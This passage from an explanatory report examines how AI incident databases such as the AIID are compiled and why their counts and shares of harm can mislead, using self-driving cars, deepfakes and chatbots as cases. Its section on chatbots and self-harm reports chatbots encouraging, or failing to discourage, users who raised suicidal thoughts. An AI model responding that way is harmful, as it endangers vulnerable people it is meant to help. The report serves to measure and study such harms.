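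By the looser measure, filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Changes to Google's search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, mentioned no such risk in its filings before or afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues think companies leave out such harms because the harms rarely cost them anything, though the study had no data on costs.

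Matching incidents to listed companies also reduced the share involving malicious use, from 43% of the 9,001 incidents to 8% of the 1,901 that matched. Scammers, for example, are not listed companies, so their incidents dropped out of the sample.

### Why the mix of harms changes

Together, the older and newer studies seem to show that AI harm has changed. Wei and Zhou labelled 11 of 150 incidents, or 7%, as unethical or illegal use. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version of the data from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* in which malicious actors account for 567 of 1,498 incidents, or 38%. In 2022 service robots were the largest application area, whereas the most common purpose in the MIT tracker is generating deepfake video.

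Some of the difference is surely real, because few people could make a convincing fake video in 2021 and now almost anyone can. But the two percentages also measure different things. Wei and Zhou's illegal uses include YouTube's algorithm recommending unsuitable videos to children, which involves no malicious user of AI. They also allowed several labels per incident, while the MIT tool assigns only one.

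Even with identical categories, a share depends on more than how often a harm happens. If $N_k$ is the number of harmful events of type $k$ in the world and $p_k$ is the chance that one of them enters the database, then the share of type $k$ among the entries is

$$s_k = \frac{N_k\,p_k}{\sum_j N_j\,p_j}$$

Suppose that 1,000 deepfake frauds and 1,000 biased hiring decisions happen every year. In 2022, 1% of the frauds and 5% of the hiring decisions enter the database, which gives 10 fraud entries and 50 hiring entries, so fraud makes up 17% of the total. By 2025 newspapers have become interested in deepfakes, and 10% of the frauds enter the database. That year has 100 fraud entries and 50 hiring entries, so fraud's share has risen to 67% even though the number of frauds is the same.

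A category's share of incidents can also fall while its count rises. Wei and Zhou's labels for racial and gender discrimination cover at most 57 incidents, or 38% of their sample. The newer data have 243 incidents of discrimination and toxic content, more than four times as many, but these are only 16% of the total. The share fell because incidents involving deepfakes and scams increased, so the lower share doesn't show that AI discriminates less.

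An incident's chances of entering the database have probably changed. In their roundup for February to April 2026, the editors of the AI Incident Database (2026) wrote that deepfake scams are prominent in the news and therefore in what they add. Who submits incidents has also changed. In May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, Atherton had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents, or 23%. Atherton's later total on the leaderboard is 902 of roughly 1,460. If the two tallies count the same thing, Atherton submitted about nine in ten of the incidents added in between, and the recent mix of harms reflects one editor's searches far more than the earlier mix did.

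## What the yearly counts show about trends

The database's yearly totals might show whether AI does more damage each year, even if its mix of harms is unreliable. Many people take these totals from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The AIID had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, but 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) quotes 149 for 2023 from the previous edition of the report.

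Williams and Scurrell take these numbers as a sign that documented harm is accelerating and that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can check its safety. The totals rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, so the growth rate was high but nearly constant.

There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the database is growing faster. It held 962 incidents in March 2025, 1,200 in mid-October 2025 and 1,597 in July 2026. Editors added about 34 incidents a month from March to October 2025 and about 44 a month from then to July 2026, although some new entries describe old events.

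The OECD's automated monitor has much higher totals. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID has for all of 2025, and its six-month average was 326 a month. Stanford HAI points out that both sources show a sharp increase. Both also depend on the news, so both counts would rise if newspapers became more interested in AI, even without more incidents.

### Past years keep changing

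Stanford HAI warns that the totals for earlier years can change as the database grows. Its chart starts in 2012, although the database opened in 2020, so the institute must count incidents by the year they happened. In mid-2026, editors added a wrongful arrest from June 2021, which raised the total for 2021.

The 2025 and 2026 editions both give 233 incidents for 2024. Editors very likely added more incidents from 2024 between the two editions, so Stanford probably reused the older figure. This would make the comparison with 2025 fairer, since editors would have had about the same time to add late entries for both years. In a single snapshot, they have had longer to add entries for older years, which makes recent growth look smaller than it was.

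Wei and Zhou's sample of 150 incidents shows another pattern for the early years, with incidents rising until 2016, falling until 2019 and reaching their maximum in 2020. Wei and Zhou connect the 2016 peak with rapid progress in AI, such as AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the 2020 peak with growing public concern about AI ethics.

Progress in AI is a poor explanation for the 2016 peak, because the number of incidents fell over the next three years while AI did not get worse or less common. Public concern is a more plausible explanation for the 2020 peak, but the database also opened that year. Contributors could then submit new events as they happened, while many older ones came from existing lists. This difference alone could produce a peak in 2020. The sample also averages only 12 or 13 incidents a year, so a few extra entries could create a peak in any year.

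### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that can raise an incident count. Exposure ($E$) is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per exposure ($h$) is the number of harmful events per mile or conversation. Reporting propensity ($r$) is the chance that a harmful event passes all six filters and ends up in the database. The count is then

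$$C = E \times h \times r$$

If self-driving cars cover 10 million miles, cause five harmful events per million miles, and one event in ten enters the database, the count is five. The count would double if the cars drove twice as far, caused twice as many harmful events per mile, or had twice the share of those events covered by newspapers. Only the rate of harm per mile, or per use for other AI systems, shows whether using AI is becoming more dangerous.

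Between 2024 and 2025 the count rose by a factor of 362/233, or 1.55. Many combinations of the three factors would produce this rise:

| Exposure | Reporting propensity | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Unchanged | Up 55% | Unchanged |
| Doubled | Halved | Up 55% |

The last row is possible because journalists may lose interest in AI failures as they become routine.

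Choosing between these rows requires measuring exposure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for the most advanced AI systems. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The paper combines AIID incidents, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as counts of banned accounts, into an incident index, and compares it with a usage index built from several measures of use. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew almost fourfold and the usage index about 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%.

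The size of this fall depends heavily on how one measures use. AIID incidents involving these systems roughly doubled while business spending on them grew 25-fold, so incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. OpenAI's moderation actions grew almost as fast as ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025, so actions per message fell by only 12.5%.

Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported. This could explain the whole 91% drop only if an incident's chance of entering the database had fallen by a factor of more than 11 in two years, which seems unlikely. But business spending is also a poor measure of opportunities for harm, since most of the incidents in their index involve consumers.

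### A test against California's collision reports

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where the database can be compared with mandatory records. Companies that test them on the state's public roads must report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and report their mileage every year. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these collisions with the AIID's vehicle incidents month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. McGregor is a co-author of the paper.

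The AIID listed between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV listed up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means none. The AIID count therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Abraham and colleagues also shifted the series by up to six months, in case newspapers reported collisions late. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a delay of two months, which could still be due to chance.

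They then used a set of rules to sort each month into one of six phases, adapted from the study of epidemics, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". They did this separately for the two series, which agreed in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two series achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} = 0.062$$

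Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. As with Krippendorff's alpha, a value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, so the AIID count is almost no evidence of which phase the collisions were in.

In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk measure that Abraham and colleagues calculated from the AIID rose slightly. They attribute the rise to a surge in news coverage.

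Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different sets of events. Besides California's test vehicles, the AIID series includes Teslas with a human supervising, incidents in other states, and a case involving the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The AIID also had no incidents in 54% of months. These months were classed as a phase that the rules never assigned to the DMV data, so the two series could agree in at most 46% of months. Abraham and colleagues say the period is 85 months long, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months, so the exact results need checking. A corrected test would probably still show a weak relationship, because a series with so few incidents a month can't closely track changes in the number of collisions.

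The mileage data give a rough estimate of harm per mile driven. From December 2020 to November 2024 the AIID had 39 vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles driven in California. The monthly rate declined, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that growing use explains the number of incidents better than growing danger does. But the decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.274), since chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

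Mandatory crash reports for the whole country support a firmer conclusion, that automated driving became safer per mile between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues found that reported crashes of automated vehicles nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that mileage more than tripled, from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of the industry, for which they averaged two estimates, 49% and 68%. Using 68% would lower the mileage and raise the 2025 rate to about 7.5, still well below the 2024 rate.

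### Deepfakes and reporting delays

There are no mandatory records of deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute for a measure of exposure, they used the number of stars (public bookmarks) that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake".

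The raw count of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. After the adjustments, Abraham and colleagues place a lasting increase in risk earlier, in March 2022, and connect it with the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion. The date is too uncertain to support this explanation. When they made old stars lose their value faster, the estimated date moved to February 2022, and a rerun at the original rate put it in September 2021. When they divided the series into more periods, the biggest jump came in January 2023, when the average rose from 0.7 incidents a month to 6.7. Deepfake incidents clearly became far more common in the database, but the analysis can't show which tool was responsible, if any single tool was.

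The choice of exposure measure also affects the most recent results. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the data, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-term average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk returned to normal. It would be unwise to conclude that it did, because a star takes one click and doesn't show that anyone made a deepfake.

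Publicity can also affect later counts. According to Abraham and colleagues, Atherton wrote on the database's blog in early 2026 that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported as a study's finding that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Articles like this may lead more journalists to look for deepfake fraud, and their stories can become new entries in the database.

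Deepfakes also reach the news faster than vehicle incidents. Abraham and colleagues give a mean delay between incident and report of 170 days for vehicles and 17 days for deepfakes. The median delay for deepfakes after 2021 is one day, but comparing that with the vehicle mean would exaggerate the difference, because a few very late reports can raise a mean a lot while hardly changing a median.

This matters most for the latest year. A count made in January will already contain most of December's deepfakes but may lack many of the autumn's vehicle incidents. Deepfakes' share of recent harm will then look larger than it will once the remaining reports arrive.

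### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how often chatbots responded badly when people in the United States raised suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted every such conversation as exposure, and classed it as harmful if the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
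| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

On these estimates, harm per exposure fell by 44% while the number of entries rose sixfold. Exposure tripled, so by the three-factor formula, the chance that a harm became an entry must have risen by a factor of about 3.6 (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 ≈ 6). The sixfold rise is itself uncertain, because only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual cases. The rest are safety tests or broader reports.

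The estimates for conversations rely mostly on data from OpenAI. The company reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that this share was the same throughout both years and for every company's chatbot, and applied it to the estimated number of American users. They used OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations to estimate that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of cases until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that these rates also applied to real conversations and to other companies' chatbots.

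The 0.15% affects exposure and harm equally, so it cancels out of harm per exposure. The 44% improvement therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. If chatbots from other companies made up 40% of use and didn't improve at all, harm per exposure would still fall by about 27%. The absolute numbers are less reliable, because chatbots probably do better in ordinary conversations than in tests designed to be difficult.

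Mengesha and colleagues give a weight of 58.6% to the classification "mitigating", which means that exposure rises while harm per exposure falls or stays level. They assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and drew many random values within those ranges. About 82% of the draws were mitigating and 13% were "escalating", where exposure and harm per exposure both rise. The method then reduces both weights because the draws gave different classifications, leaving 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for "unclassifiable". The researchers chose the error ranges by rough judgement, so the weights are less precise than the decimal place suggests.

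### Reasons to use the counts anyway

The counts do provide a lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues matched six AIID incidents from 2022 to wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition, while an American Civil Liberties Union list had two documented cases for that year. If the allegations are true, there were at least six such arrests. But a rising lower bound doesn't prove that the true number is rising. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend in these arrests because nobody knows how often state and local police use the technology.

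A single well-documented incident may also be enough to reveal a new kind of harm before anybody has statistics on it. Abraham and colleagues read the entries on self-driving cars and dated the arrival of this risk on California's roads to Waymo's first incident, in February 2016, when there was only one incident to count.

The best argument for using the counts to study trends is that a constant bias cancels out. If 1% of harmful events enter the database every year, the count will be far too low, but it will still double when the number of harmful events doubles. Mengesha and colleagues make this argument, provided that the measurement method stays the same. Their figures for investment scams fit it fairly well. AIID incidents involving deepfake investment scams rose about 60%, from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, while complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose about 50%.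 The agreement may be a coincidence, because most of the complaints didn't mention AI.

The argument fails when the chance of an event entering the database changes. That chance probably has changed, because press interest in deepfakes has grown and so has Atherton's share of the submissions. The bias also can't be assumed constant for a total that combines many kinds of harm, because an increase in well-reported harms raises the total far more than an equal increase in harms that rarely make the news. Mengesha and colleagues require at least three matching incidents in each period for comparisons based only on a database, so by their own rule the two self-harm entries from 2024 are too few to establish a trend.
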